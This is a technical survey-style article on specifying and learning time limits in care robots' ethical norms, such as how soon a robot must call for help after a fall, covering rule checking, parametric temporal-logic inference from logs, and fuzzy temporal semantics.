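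A defeater cannot serve the same purpose in every case. Under the definitions of Yaman and colleagues, a rule uses the values its measures have at the moment of the trigger. An exception such as "unless there is smoke" would therefore apply if the detector was already sounding when the woman fell, but not if it went off a minute later.

Designers can also split the action in two. For a different conflict, Yaman and colleagues propose separate events for calls about a fall and calls about a failed attempt at dressing, since the support team may need different information. ALMI could also have separate events for fire calls and fall calls. The woman's refusal would then ban only the call about her fall, for as long as the designers thought right.

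### When the patient cannot answer

Another check found a more basic fault in the fall rule. Unconscious people need help most but cannot assent, so the original rule banned the robot from calling for help during the first 4 minutes and did not require a call afterwards. Feng and colleagues' tool finds faults of this kind by comparing the full rule set with a list of things the robot must remain able to do. Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent.

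The repaired rule gives the robot 4 minutes to call for help for an unconscious woman, the same as for a woman who asks for a hand up. Another defeater could set a shorter limit when someone does not respond, as the dressing robot's rule does for a cold room. The check could not have suggested this defeater, because its list included calling for help for an unresponsive person but gave no time limit for the call.

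### A robot that calls too late

With time limits, engineers can also test a robot's design before building the robot. They draw the control software as a diagram in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rule forbids.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical ALMI design in which the engineers have mistakenly given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The tool returns a sequence of events that begins at mealtime. The robot informs the user and goes to fetch the ingredients, and then the person falls. The robot takes three tocks to abandon the fetching and two more to establish that the person assents and to call. The five tocks between the fall and the call exceed the 4-minute limit, so the engineers must revise the design.

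If each tock marks a minute, two events with four tocks between them may be anywhere from just over 3 to just under 5 minutes apart. The tool can confirm that more than 4 minutes have passed only at the fifth tock, so a check that counts in minutes could pass a call that came 4 minutes and 50 seconds after the fall. The implementation by Yaman and colleagues converts all limits to seconds, which reduces this error to less than a second.

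The model also leaves out the time it takes to ask for assent. Under the language's definitions, the user's answer is available to the rule at the moment of the fall. A real robot has to ask and wait, and someone who has just hit her head may take a while to answer. In the sequence above, the robot learns of the person's assent only at the end. The designers must decide how much of the 4 minutes the robot may spend waiting, and what it should do if the answer is unclear.

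### Disputing a number

None of these checks would have flagged a rule that says "promptly", because it has no value of p or d to compare. A number also gives people something definite to object to. For example, an engineer following an extra requirement made the dressing robot call support within 1 minute of a fall if the user agrees. Another rule delays a call to support for 2 minutes after the robot abandons dressing, so that the user has a chance to agree to another attempt. FDR produced a case in which the two limits conflict: the user falls, and the robot then starts dressing the user and abandons the attempt. Yaman and colleagues suggest that a domain expert might then judge the 1-minute limit too strict, or might keep it and separate the two kinds of call.

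The number is easy to change once people agree on a new one. Calinescu and colleagues point out that designers can update a guardrail after an emergency protocol changes, without fully retraining the robot.

In the nine case studies of Feng and colleagues, teams that included ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them find 62 problems. Kolyakov and colleagues also report 233 rules but count 40 problems, without explaining the difference. These counts cover conflicts, redundant rules and similar faults, but not time limits that were too long or too short for the people concerned.

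In a small study by Kleijwegt and colleagues, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology repaired sets of rules into which the researchers had planted faults. With a language model explaining the faults and suggesting repairs, both groups fixed all four within the 25 minutes allowed, and one group took 12.5 minutes. Without the model, on a different set of rules, each group fixed two of four. Both groups worked with the model first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison. The researchers counted a set as repaired when the checker found no more conflicts, so a participant could succeed by changing a time limit until the warning disappeared, whether or not the new limit was reasonable.

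A designer can test a time limit against a stated concern, which in these tools is a description of something that must never happen. If she wrote that nobody should lie on the floor for 3 minutes without a call, the tool of Feng and colleagues would report that a 4-minute limit is insufficient to prevent this. That result would depend entirely on the 3 minutes she supplied, and the tool cannot check whether that number is better founded than the 4.

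Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders may interpret the same value differently and fail to agree on a requirement, and they call for better methods of deliberation. They are also willing to cancel a robot if its stakeholders cannot agree. But they don't specify what evidence should decide between a limit of 2 minutes and one of 4. A nursing home could base the limit on records of how quickly its own staff respond, or it could ask residents and nurses directly. Medical evidence about the harm done by each further minute on the floor would also be relevant, but none of the SLEEC papers named here cites any for its limits.

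## How can a time bound be learned from examples of behaviour?

A program can learn a time bound from a log of past behaviour, such as a nursing home's record of when staff find a resident on the floor and when they call for help. The designer writes the norm as G(fall → F[0,τ] call) and leaves τ open, and the program searches for values of τ that agree with the recorded cases.

Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2011) introduced parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) for this purpose in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*. PSTL is STL in which unknown parameters can replace signal thresholds and the limits of time intervals. A template is a PSTL formula with a fixed form and open parameters. When the designer replaces each parameter with a number, the template becomes an ordinary STL formula, which is true or false of any given recording. The validity domain is the set of parameter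 values that make the formula true of that recording.

Suppose a nurse found a resident one night and called 70 seconds later. For that recording, the validity domain of the fall template contains every τ of 70 seconds or more. On another night the delay was 95 seconds, so τ must be at least 95. A bound that fits both nights must lie in both validity domains, so Asarin and colleagues take the overlap when they have several recordings. A further recording can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged.

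### Searching for the edge

Asarin and colleagues give a parameter positive polarity if a larger value makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if a larger value makes it harder. In the fall norm, τ has positive polarity, because any call within 60 seconds is also a call within 90. In the norm about leaving the woman in peace for a while, τ has negative polarity.

Polarity lets a program find the edge of a validity domain without trying every value. Suppose it looks for the smallest τ between 0 and 300 seconds that fits delays of 40, 70 and 95 seconds. It tries 150 first. The formula is true for all three nights, so it is also true for every larger value, and the program can ignore everything above 150. It then tries 75. The formula is false for the night with the 95-second delay, so the program can ignore everything below 75. The next trials are 112.5 (true) and 93.75 (false).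 Each trial halves the remaining range, which is less than a second wide after nine trials.

The fall norm doesn't really need this search, because the answer is the longest delay in the log. The search is useful when a norm contains two durations, as in "come back soon and sit with her for a while". Its template is

F[0,s] G[0,d] present

where s limits how soon the robot must be back and d is how long it must then stay. Raising s makes the norm easier to keep, and raising d makes it harder. Suppose that on one evening the robot came back after 4 minutes, stayed for 6, left for 2 minutes to answer a bell, and then sat with the woman for 28. This recording satisfies "back within 4 minutes, stay for 6". It also satisfies "back within 12 minutes, stay for 28", but not "back within 4 minutes, stay for 28". The two versions that fit lie on the frontier of the validity domain, where a designer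 can tighten one duration only by loosening the other. Nothing in the recording favours one version over the other.

Asarin and colleagues first computed validity domains exactly, by algebra. Their template had three parameters and required a signal to drop back below a threshold after a disturbance and stay there. The exact method took 84 seconds on a signal with 16 sampled points and produced 37,709 inequalities. With 32 points, it had not finished after ten minutes. They then extended binary search to several parameters. This works because if a combination of values fits, all looser ones do too, and if it fails, all stricter ones also fail. The search approximated the frontier for the same signal with 1,024 points, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

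Some parameters have no fixed polarity. If a nurse says "look in on her again in a while", a designer might require a visit within a ten-minute window that opens after s minutes. A visit after 35 minutes fits s = 30 but not s = 10 or s = 60. The validity domain still exists, but a program can no longer rule out half the range with each value it tests.

### Choosing a value within the range

Suppose the head nurse reviews five of the robot's calls. She accepts the calls made after 40, 70 and 95 seconds and rejects those made after 180 and 300 seconds as too late. The formula must be true of the calls she accepts and false of those she rejects, so τ must be at least 95 seconds and less than 180. Any τ in that range agrees with all five judgements.

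The bound is 95 seconds with a tightest-fit rule, 137.5 with a midpoint rule, and just under 180 with a loosest-fit rule, or 179 if the robot counts in whole seconds. The three bounds lead to different verdicts only for delays that the nurse has not judged. A call after 100 seconds breaks the norm only under the tightest fit, and a call after 150 seconds keeps it only under the loosest.

If the nurse had reviewed only the three acceptable calls, the validity domain would run from 95 seconds to infinity, with no midpoint or loosest value to choose. Asarin and colleagues likewise have recordings of what happened but none of what must not happen, so they look for the smallest values that fit.

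In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues built a program that learns from acceptable examples alone. They explain that robustness, the usual score for STL formulas, fails here because it measures how far a recording is from violating a formula, so it rises as the formula gets weaker. In their example, a car slows to a speed of 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. The formula "the speed drops to 8 or less within six seconds" has a robustness of 0. With 1,000 in place of 8, the robustness is 992, although the formula now barely constrains the car.

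The TeLEx score instead peaks close to the edge of the validity domain. For an "eventually" over the window from t₁ to t₂, the program multiplies the score by

2 / (1 + exp(γ(t₂ − t₁ + 1)))

where γ determines how strongly the score depends on the window's length. This factor shrinks as the window grows. For an "always", the exponent has the opposite sign, so the factor grows with the window. In the fall norm with γ = 0.01, the factor is 0.55 when τ is 95 and 0.28 when τ is 180. Below 95 the whole score is negative, because the call after 95 seconds would violate the formula. The highest score is therefore at 95.

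For the norm about leaving the woman in peace, suppose the robot came back after 30, 45 and 50 minutes on three days and nobody minded. The program would set τ to just under 30 minutes, the longest time that the robot left her in peace on all three days. For both norms, the tightest fit is the strictest version that the examples satisfy.

Jha and colleagues tested the program on a simulation in which two agents guard a grid and each walks to the nearest intruder. From 1,000 time steps, it learned that the agents dealt with every intruder within 39.001 steps of its appearance, which is the same kind of time bound as the one in the fall norm. The longest real gap was presumably 39 steps, and the extra thousandth comes from the numerical search. In another test, on 221 seconds of recorded driving in California, the team set the time windows themselves, so the program learned only limits on speed,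 steering angle and torque, such as a speed of at most 22.01 during a sharp turn. The researchers did not check the learned values on a second simulation or a second drive.

A tightest fit depends entirely on the slowest accepted call. If the nurse accepted 500 calls within 40 seconds and one after 95, τ would still be 95. Asarin and colleagues write that choosing values deep inside the validity domain instead may be safer, because the formula then holds more robustly, and they suggest showing the user the trade-offs between tightness and robustness.

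For a norm, the choice of τ determines who a mistake affects. With a τ of 95, a checking program may report the robot for calls that nobody would have criticised. With a τ of 179, the woman may wait longer than the nurse would have accepted. A designer could use both numbers, so that the robot plans to call within 95 seconds and the checking program reports a breach only from 180 seconds.

### A delay with a good excuse

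Suppose the nurse reviews a sixth call, made after 200 seconds, and accepts it because the robot was supporting another resident and could not safely stop to call. No single τ fits all six judgements, because accepting this call requires τ to be at least 200 seconds, while rejecting the 180-second call requires it to be below 180.

One response is to tolerate some errors. The table counts the judgements that each range of τ gets wrong.

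| τ in seconds | Acceptable calls that the bound rejects | Late calls that the bound accepts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to just under 95 | 95, 200 | none | 2 |
| 95 to just under 180 | 200 | none | 1 |
| 180 to just under 200 | 200 | 180 | 2 |
| 200 to just under 300 | none | 180 | 1 |
| 300 or more | none | 180, 300 | 2 |

Minimising only the number of errors does not distinguish a bound of 95 seconds from one of 299. *Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, by Basset, Dang and colleagues, limits the two kinds of error separately. Its examples are heart recordings in which experts have marked the beats, and a formula may miss a beat or report one that isn't there. The method finds the parameter values that respect both limits, and it can also find which pairs of limits are achievable. For the six calls, a designer who allows one wrongly rejected call and no wrongly accepted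 ones gets a τ from 95 to just under 180. If she allows the reverse, she gets a τ from 200 to just under 300. She therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before fitting the bound. Since a late call can leave an injured person on the floor, most designers would probably choose the lower range.

The nurse would accept the same delay again for the same reason, so tolerating the error wrongly treats her sixth judgement as a slip. With a τ of 95, the checking program would report a breach every time the robot rightly kept hold of a resident, and a robot that planned to satisfy the formula might let go of the resident.

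The designer can instead make the bound depend on context, with one rule for a robot whose hands are free and another for a robot that is holding somebody:

G((fall ∧ ¬holding) → F[0,τ₁] call)

G((fall ∧ holding) → F[0,τ₂] call)

Here ∧ means "and". If the robot was free during the other five calls, τ₁ lies between 95 and 180 as before. τ₂ is at least 200 and has no upper limit, because the nurse has not yet judged any call too late while the robot was holding somebody. Each context needs its own accepted and rejected examples, and one accepted call is very little evidence.

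A different template might need only one bound. Suppose the robot settled the other resident in a chair 130 seconds after finding the woman, and called 70 seconds after that. If the time limit starts when the robot is free to call, the sixth call has a delay of 70 seconds, and any τ from 95 to just under 180 fits all six judgements. But under this template, a robot could also spend twenty minutes holding somebody upright without calling and still comply, which the nurse might not accept.

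Researchers have fitted separate parameters for different contexts in driving and navigation. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) fits a template to each recorded driving scene separately. People first label the driver's general behaviour by hand, and the method then sets each remaining parameter to the value at which the recording only just satisfies the formula. For example, it sets a distance parameter to the closest the car came to the target lane. *APPLD* (2020) does not use STL, but it learns several groups of navigation settings from one drive in which a person steers the robot, and it switches between them as the surroundings change. On two robots, the learned settings performed better than all the alternatives tested.

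Neither system learned a deadline for a norm. Using contexts also risks overfitting. If every recorded call had its own context, some set of bounds would fit any judgements, but those bounds would be useless for the next fall.

### People walking towards a robot

The studies closest to learning a social norm in this way are about people who meet a robot on their path. For *Formalizing Trajectories in Human-Robot Encounters via Probabilistic STL Inference* (2021), Linard, Torre and colleagues recruited 50 people online to play a game. Each player steered a figure towards a flag while a virtual Pepper, a humanoid robot, came towards them along the same path. Each person played 20 rounds, which produced 1,000 trajectories, sampled ten times a second. The researchers set aside 127 trajectories that ended in a collision and removed those that swerved unusually far or took more than 115 time steps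 (11.5 seconds), which left 814.

Their program divides the game into time windows. Within each window it learns one or more regions and requires a trajectory to pass through one of them at least once. In the learned formula, players are to the left or right of the robot's path at some point between 5.1 and 5.5 seconds, and there is a single region before and after that interval. The program therefore learned times as well as positions, but these times describe when players usually swerved. Nobody had judged how late a player may swerve. The last window ends at step 114, the final step of a 115-step trajectory counted from zero. This limit almost certainly comes from the researchers' rule for discarding slow players.

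Linard and colleagues cross-validated the method by repeatedly fitting the formula to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. On average, the formula accepted 56.3% of the good trajectories and rejected 81.5% of the collisions. The balance between these rates depends on a tightness setting. With a loose setting, the formula accepted 85% of the good trajectories and rejected 65% of the collisions, while with a tight one it accepted 32% and rejected 93%.

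In a second study, *Inference of Multi-Class STL Specifications for Multi-Label Human-Robot Encounters*, Linard, Torre and colleagues (2022) gave 50 new players different motives. Depending on the round, the player was carrying something fragile, taking a walk or in a hurry, and the points on offer changed to match. The researchers kept 842 of 900 trajectories, including 199 collisions as a fourth class. They also labelled a trajectory from a "walk" round "hurry" if it stayed close, at every moment, to one from a "hurry" round, and 98 trajectories had all three motive labels. An extra label therefore means that two paths were similar, not that a player thought both descriptions fit.

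This time the program learned both ends of each time window, along with the edges of a rectangle. Its templates require the player to enter the rectangle at some point in the window, to stay inside it throughout, or to stay out of it throughout. In cross-validation, the better of the two methods had an average overlap of 0.57 between predicted and actual labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.19 for a simple neural network. The motives were hard to tell apart, and even when fitted to all the data, the basic method classified 57 of the 146 trajectories labelled only "hurry" as ordinary walks. If hurrying and strolling overlap this much in a game that rewards players for behaving differently, a robot may struggle to recognise its context before applying a context-specific bound.

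Both studies tested the formulas on other trajectories from the same game, so the results do not show whether the time windows would suit a corridor or a crowd. Neither study collected people's judgements of whether the trajectories were socially acceptable. In the first study, Linard and colleagues proposed to generate robot movements from the formula, show them to people and use their reactions to refine the formula.

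### Newer methods

The work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns robot tasks and general methods. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach for Parametric Signal Temporal Logic* (Gasco Claramunt, 2025), a master's thesis, comes closest to the problem of "for a while". A domain expert writes a template such as "the robot must inspect Area 1 for t₁ minutes", and a program searches for the durations that best reproduce experts' trajectories. The program recovered the parameters with an error below 10%, apart from some edge cases, and 20 to 25 expert trajectories were enough for accurate results. A nursing home could plausibly collect that many recorded calls. But these results measure how well the program recovers the limits behind a task that experts have already demonstrated, and a resident who has hit her head may need a limit that no demonstration contains.

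*ILCL* (2025) learns constraints from demonstrations in a logic that can express thresholds and the order of events but not clock times. It can learn that a call follows a fall, or how close a robot may come to a person, but it cannot learn a deadline, so the fall norm would again require only that the robot eventually calls.

Other programs learn the form of the formula as well as its numbers. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) starts from recordings labelled 1 for desired behaviour or −1 for the opposite, and looks for a formula that separates them. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes one such learner, a neural network called TLINet. TLINet learns time bounds by adjusting the two ends of each time window in small steps. It also learns whether the operator should be "always" or "eventually"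 and how to join the parts of a formula with "and" or "or". A program with this much freedom might not return a rule about delay. If the head nurse happened to accept three daytime calls and reject two night-time ones, a formula about the light in the corridor would separate them perfectly.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses new situations in which the mix of cases differs from the one used for learning, but the right answer for each case stays the same. A nursing home that learns from falls in bedrooms and then has more falls in bathrooms might fit this description. Using the same examples in a hospital ward might not, since staff there may want a quicker call for exactly the same fall, and the nursing home's examples contain no evidence of that.

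In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a model that can interpret video watches somebody perform a task and writes a set of templates, but it may not supply any numbers. A program then fits the thresholds and time limits to 70% of a collection of successful robot trajectories and uses the other 30% to discard formulas that those trajectories do not satisfy. For the task of pushing a cube, one of the seven templates requires the cube to start moving towards the goal and then reach it within a time h, which the program learns.

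Atasever and colleagues used the fitted formulas as rewards to train robots. On four manipulation tasks, the robots succeeded at some point in 85.8% of attempts on average, compared with 81.5% with the tasks' existing rewards. These success rates measure the trained robots' performance, so the time limits in the formulas could still be longer or shorter than the tasks require. The held-out trajectories come from the same collection as the rest, so they test the formulas on further successes at the same task.

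In this method, a time limit reflects how long a successful robot takes, which is sensible for pushing a cube. But if a designer set the limit for the fall norm in the same way, a robot with a slow telephone connection would be allowed more time to call than a robot with a fast one.

### When the habit is bad

People's habits can distort the limit as well. Suppose the night shift is short of staff, and the log shows calls after 240, 300 and 360 seconds. The tightest limit that fits is 360 seconds. It describes the log correctly, but residents, families and the staff themselves may think that six minutes is far too long. A robot that followed this limit could wait six minutes even when it had nothing else to do.

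Removing unusually slow cases does not help when all cases are slow. Linard and colleagues discarded trajectories that took more than two standard deviations longer than average. For the three night-time calls, that rule would remove only delays above roughly 400 seconds, so it would keep all three.

A log of delays is evidence of what people do, but it doesn't record what they demand of others, which a norm requires under Malle and colleagues' definition. *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (2020), which covers rules such as keeping a robot arm away from a wine glass, describes its learned specifications as "the observed regularities in the human behavior". Asarin and colleagues similarly wanted short, readable descriptions of experimental data, for example in biology, where a scientist wants to know what cells do, not what they ought to do.

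A fitted formula can even describe a regularity that nobody intended. In the surveillance simulation, the TeLEx program also learned that the two agents always stayed at least 4.998 units apart. They had no rule about distance, but stayed apart because each walked to the nearest intruder and there were never more than two intruders. A robot that took this regularity as a norm would keep that distance as if it were required.

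The simplest remedy is to label violations. The head nurse's rejection of the 180-second call keeps τ below 180, however slow the rest of the staff are. This assumes that she judges by the norm and not by what she is used to, and after ten years on a slow ward she might accept six minutes. It also assumes that somebody noticed the late calls and objected. On a ward where nobody complains, the log will contain no labelled violations.

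The nurse must also base her labels on the delay. In the methods that use the labels 1 and −1, each label applies to a whole recording. If she rejected the 180-second call because the robot had tried to lift the woman first, that call would not be evidence that 180 seconds is too long. The upper limit would then be 300 seconds, the delay in the next call she rejected.

A nursing home could also learn the time bound from its best nurses alone, as Gasco Claramunt does with expert trajectories. This assumes that an expert's timing is part of her expertise and that she does no more than the norm requires. If the best nurse always has a telephone in her pocket and calls within 15 seconds, the tightest bound that fits her behaviour is 15 seconds. A colleague who calls after 40 seconds would then violate the learned bound, even though nobody on the ward thinks a call must come that fast.

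*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) presents a method that can learn from imperfect demonstrators but assumes that they try to limit their effort. If a candidate formula would have allowed a much easier way of acting, it is probably too weak, because the demonstrator would have acted that way. In the nursing home, a nurse who abandons a medicine round to make the call gives better evidence of a strict norm than one who was already holding the telephone. To use this evidence, a program would need to know how much extra effort interrupting the round causes her. The method also cannot yet reliably handle mislabelled demonstrations.

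Ranking the examples by quality would let poor ones count for less. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) ranks demonstrations automatically by how well each satisfies a set of STL specifications. But someone must write those specifications first, and a specification for calling promptly needs the τ that the nursing home is trying to learn.

People could rank the calls themselves, for instance by comparing them in pairs. This avoids the circularity but still gives no time bound. The head nurse would probably prefer the quicker call in every pair, which puts the five original calls in the order 40, 70, 95, 180 and 300 seconds. That order is compatible with any τ, so she would also have to say where in the list the calls stop being acceptable.

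## Can being late be a matter of degree?

A time bound learned from examples has the same sharp cutoff as one that a designer picks. If τ is 95 seconds, a call after 96 seconds and a call after an hour both break the norm and make the formula G(fall → F[0,τ] call) false, although the head nurse would hardly mention the first call and would be alarmed by the second. Fuzzy temporal semantics can record this difference because it allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

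### Fuzzy facts in sharp time

A temporal logic can be fuzzy without treating lateness as gradual. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini's *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic* describes an earlier logic that Lamine and Kabanza published in 2000 for monitoring mobile robots. It has the operators of LTL, but a basic fact can be partly true. If the woman has slid halfway off her bed, "she is on the floor" might have degree 0.6. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "always" takes the smallest degree a statement has at any instant, and "eventually" takes the largest.

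None of these rules depends on how much time has passed. As in LTL, the robot fully satisfies "eventually call" however late it calls, and "always" is just as strict. In an example from Frigeri and colleagues, a single outage reduces the truth value of "no power outage happened this week" to 0.

*Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012), an early version of the article, claimed that nobody had tried to make the temporal operators themselves fuzzy. The later version claims only that earlier attempts had limitations. It mentions Thiele and Kalenka (1993), who introduced operators for short and long distances in time, and Mukherjee and Dasgupta (2013), who extended a real-time logic to fuzzy intervals.

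### A penalty for each instant of delay

Frigeri and colleagues propose fuzzy-time temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of instants, as LTL does. It adds a penalty function, η (eta), which they call the avoiding function. η(k) is the fraction of the truth degree that remains after k instants of delay. It is 1 with no delay, falls with each instant until it reaches 0 after n instants, and then stays at 0.

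The degree of "soon φ" at instant i is

φ(i+1)·η(0) ⊕ φ(i+2)·η(1) ⊕ … ⊕ φ(i+n)·η(n−1)

where φ(j) is the degree of φ at instant j, and ⊕ stands for whichever rule the designer has chosen for "or". In words, φ happens at the next instant, or at the one after that with a discount, or at the one after that with a larger discount, and so on.

Suppose the care robot's log has an instant every 30 seconds, and η(0) to η(4) are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The robot finds the woman at 2:14:00 and calls at 2:15:10. The log shows the call at 2:15:30, the third instant after the discovery. The third term of the formula is therefore 1 × η(2) and all the others are 0, so "soon call" is true to degree 0.5. The degree would be 1 for a call at the first instant, 0.75 at the second, 0.25 at the fourth, and 0 from the fifth on.

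The operator "within t" starts the penalties later:

φ(i)·η(−t) ⊕ φ(i+1)·η(1−t) ⊕ … ⊕ φ(i+t+n−1)·η(n−1)

Since η is 1 for zero and negative numbers, every instant up to t counts in full. Frigeri and colleagues give the example of a meeting scheduler that needs each participant's available dates within 5 days. With the penalties above, an answer has degree 1 on day 5, 0.75 on day 6, and 0 on day 9.

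"Within" gives the robot no reason to call before time t, whereas the degree of "soon" falls with every instant the robot waits. A robot that plans for the highest degree of "soon call" will therefore call at the first instant.

Frigeri and colleagues state that "within 0" and "soon" are equivalent, but by their own definitions the two differ by one instant. A call at the instant of discovery has degree 1 under "within 0" but does not count towards "soon". A call at the next instant has degree 0.75 under "within 0" and 1 under "soon". Anyone programming the logic should follow the definitions.

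For "leave her in peace for a while", the matching operator is "lasts t", which lowers the degree when a state ends too early. Suppose an instant is now five minutes, t is six instants, and the penalties are the same as before. A robot that first interrupts the woman after 35 minutes satisfies the norm to degree 1. The degree falls to 0.75 if it interrupts her after 30 minutes, 0.5 after 25, 0.25 after 20, and 0 after 15.

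If η(1) is 0, no delay is tolerable and the penalties disappear. Frigeri and colleagues prove that their logic then reduces to ordinary LTL, if every basic fact is either true or false. "Soon" becomes "next", and "within t" becomes "at some instant from now until t". A fixed deadline is therefore a penalty function that drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

### Two late calls against one

The rule for "or" makes no difference if the robot calls only once. If it calls at the third instant and again at the fourth, the formula for "soon call" has two terms above zero, 0.5 and 0.25, and the designer's rule for "or" determines how they combine. Frigeri and colleagues consider four sets of rules, each with its own "and" and "not". In the table, a and b are the degrees of two statements.

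| Rules | a or b | a and b | not a | "Soon call" after calls at the third and fourth instants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh | the larger | the smaller | 1 − a | 0.5 |
| Gödel-Dummett | the larger | the smaller | 1 if a is 0, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Product | a + b − ab | ab | 1 if a is 0, otherwise 0 | 0.625 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, but at most 1 | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 1 − a | 0.75 |

Under the product and Łukasiewicz rules, two late calls score higher than one. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, calls at the second and third instants add up to 1.25, which is capped at 1, so a robot could skip the first instant, call at the next two and score as if it had called at once. This is wrong for the fall norm, because a second call does not make the first one any earlier. A designer should combine late calls with either Zadeh's "or" or Gödel and Dummett's, which count only the best call.

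Frigeri and colleagues noticed the same problem elsewhere in their logic. Their operator "almost always" tolerates a few exceptions, so it has to compare many ways of leaving cases out. They combine these with the maximum, whatever rules the designer chooses, because Łukasiewicz's sum would often come to 1 almost regardless of what happened. They also recommend Zadeh's or Gödel and Dummett's rules for a specification about power outages over several days, so that a long run of bad days cannot add up to a good one. But they define "soon" and "within" with the general ⊕, so a designer who picks Łukasiewicz's rules for some other reason also gets the sum for late calls.

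Łukasiewicz's rules can be a good choice where repetition matters, as Frigeri and colleagues suggest. For example, if somebody puts a 20-cent coin into a vending machine twice, the machine has received 40 cents. A norm such as "keep her company this evening" might be similar, since two short visits may be worth more than one.

The rules for "not" also matter in practice. A further norm could require the robot to tell the head nurse if it did not call soon. After a single call at the third instant, "not soon" has degree 0.5 under Zadeh's and Łukasiewicz's rules. Under the other two it has degree 0, so the robot would report only calls whose promptness was exactly 0. Of the four sets of rules, only Zadeh's gives sensible results for both the repeated call and the report to the nurse.

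### "As early as possible"

Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before it is built, have also treated timing as a matter of degree. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) presents a requirements language for systems that adapt to changing conditions, such as a failed network connection. Engineers traditionally write requirements with the word SHALL, and a system either meets them or does not. RELAX adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE and AS MANY AS POSSIBLE, which mark the requirements that a system may meet less fully when conditions are bad.

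In one example, an office must synchronise Alice's devices when she enters the room and every 30 minutes afterwards. The relaxed requirement starts the synchronisation AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER she enters and repeats it AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 30 minutes. The engineer also lists the relevant features of the environment, the sensors that can detect them, and how the two are related. Where requirements compete, the engineer also records which others would be helped or harmed by relaxing this one.

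Whittle and colleagues translate these phrases into fuzzy branching temporal logic, which Moon, Lee and Lee published in 2004. "As early as possible φ" becomes

AX≥d φ

Here A means that the formula holds on every possible course of events, and X≥d means that φ holds after a delay of d or more. The delay d is a fuzzy duration, with a membership function m that gives every possible delay a degree. The function m is 1 at a delay of zero and falls continuously as the delay grows, approaching 0 but never reaching it, because the requirement technically allows φ to happen at any later time.

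A longer journal version, also titled *RELAX*, gives the same definition, and neither version gives a formula for m. One curve with the right shape is 60/(60 + t), with t in seconds. On this curve, the robot's call would have a degree of 0.46 after 70 seconds and 0.016 after an hour. A call after a year would still have a degree slightly above 0, whereas the penalty function of Frigeri and colleagues treats every call from some instant on the same as no call.

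The formal definition leaves out part of the English phrase's meaning. If a robot's connection fails and it calls the moment the connection returns, it has called as early as possible in the ordinary sense, but m gives that call the same degree as any other call with the same delay. The engineer can list the network as a source of uncertainty, but doing so does not change the curve.

### An alarm that may not relax

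The main test of RELAX is a home for a 65-year-old widow called Mary, who has high blood pressure. The Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany described the home in a document written independently of RELAX. The home has a fridge that reads electronic tags on food packages and follows a diet plan, and cups with sensors that track how much Mary drinks.

The journal version of *RELAX* lists six requirements for this home and relaxes four:

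- The fridge detects as many food packages as possible.
- The diet plan comes as close as possible to the ideal number of calories.
- Mary's drinking stays as close as possible to the ideal during the day, and she must reach a minimum before bedtime.
- The system uses as little energy as possible in normal operation.

The other two requirements are the closest to the fall norm. The system must raise an alarm if it detects no activity by Mary for a certain number of waking hours, and it must minimise the delay once there is an alarm. Both remain invariant, meaning the system may never relax them, because Mary's health may depend on them. The number of hours is still "t.b.d.", and engineers have yet to set the acceptable delay. Mary's requirements do not use the phrase AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE.

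The first question in the RELAX procedure is whether a requirement must always hold, as a safety property must. An engineer following it for the care robot would therefore probably give the call a fixed deadline and relax the vacuuming. The conference version also keeps the emergency delay invariant, but because "minimise" already allows some flexibility. In both versions the researchers stood in for the people who would normally decide which requirements may be relaxed, so the case shows how engineers reason about emergencies but gives no evidence of what Mary or her carers would want.

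### Back to a deadline

Grading promptness by degree still produces a sharp deadline if someone sets a minimum degree. With the penalties 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, requiring a single call to be prompt to at least degree 0.5 means requiring it by the third instant. A minimum of 0.75 sets the deadline at the second instant, and a minimum of 0.25 sets it at the fourth. Every minimum above 0 corresponds to one last acceptable instant, because the penalty function falls at every instant until it reaches 0. The same is true of a continuous curve such as 60/(60 + t), where a minimum of 0.5 makes τ 60 seconds and a call a tenth of a second later fails.

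When there are several calls, the equivalent rule is longer but just as sharp. Under the product rules, a minimum degree of 0.6 accepts a call at the first or second instant, or calls at both the third and fourth. An engineer can write that in LTL with "next" and "or", without mentioning degrees. Under Zadeh's rules only the earliest call counts, so a minimum degree is always equivalent to a plain deadline.

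Anggraini (2020) uses this conversion deliberately in *Flexible requirement satisfaction in adaptive systems*. She checks relaxed requirements with UPPAAL, a program that tests models of timed systems but gives only yes-or-no results. She therefore takes an alpha cut, the set of all values whose degree is at least some chosen number α, and has UPPAAL check whether the system stays inside it. The journal version of *RELAX* makes a similar point about software for adaptive systems, most of which reacts when a measurement crosses a definite threshold. The RELAX language deliberately omits those thresholds, so engineers must add them during design.

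An alarm also has to sound or stay silent. The nursing home could use a quiet alarm below 0.75 and a loud one below 0.25, but it would then have two sharp cutoffs instead of one. A written report can avoid a cutoff by listing each call with its degree of promptness and letting the head nurse decide which were answered late.

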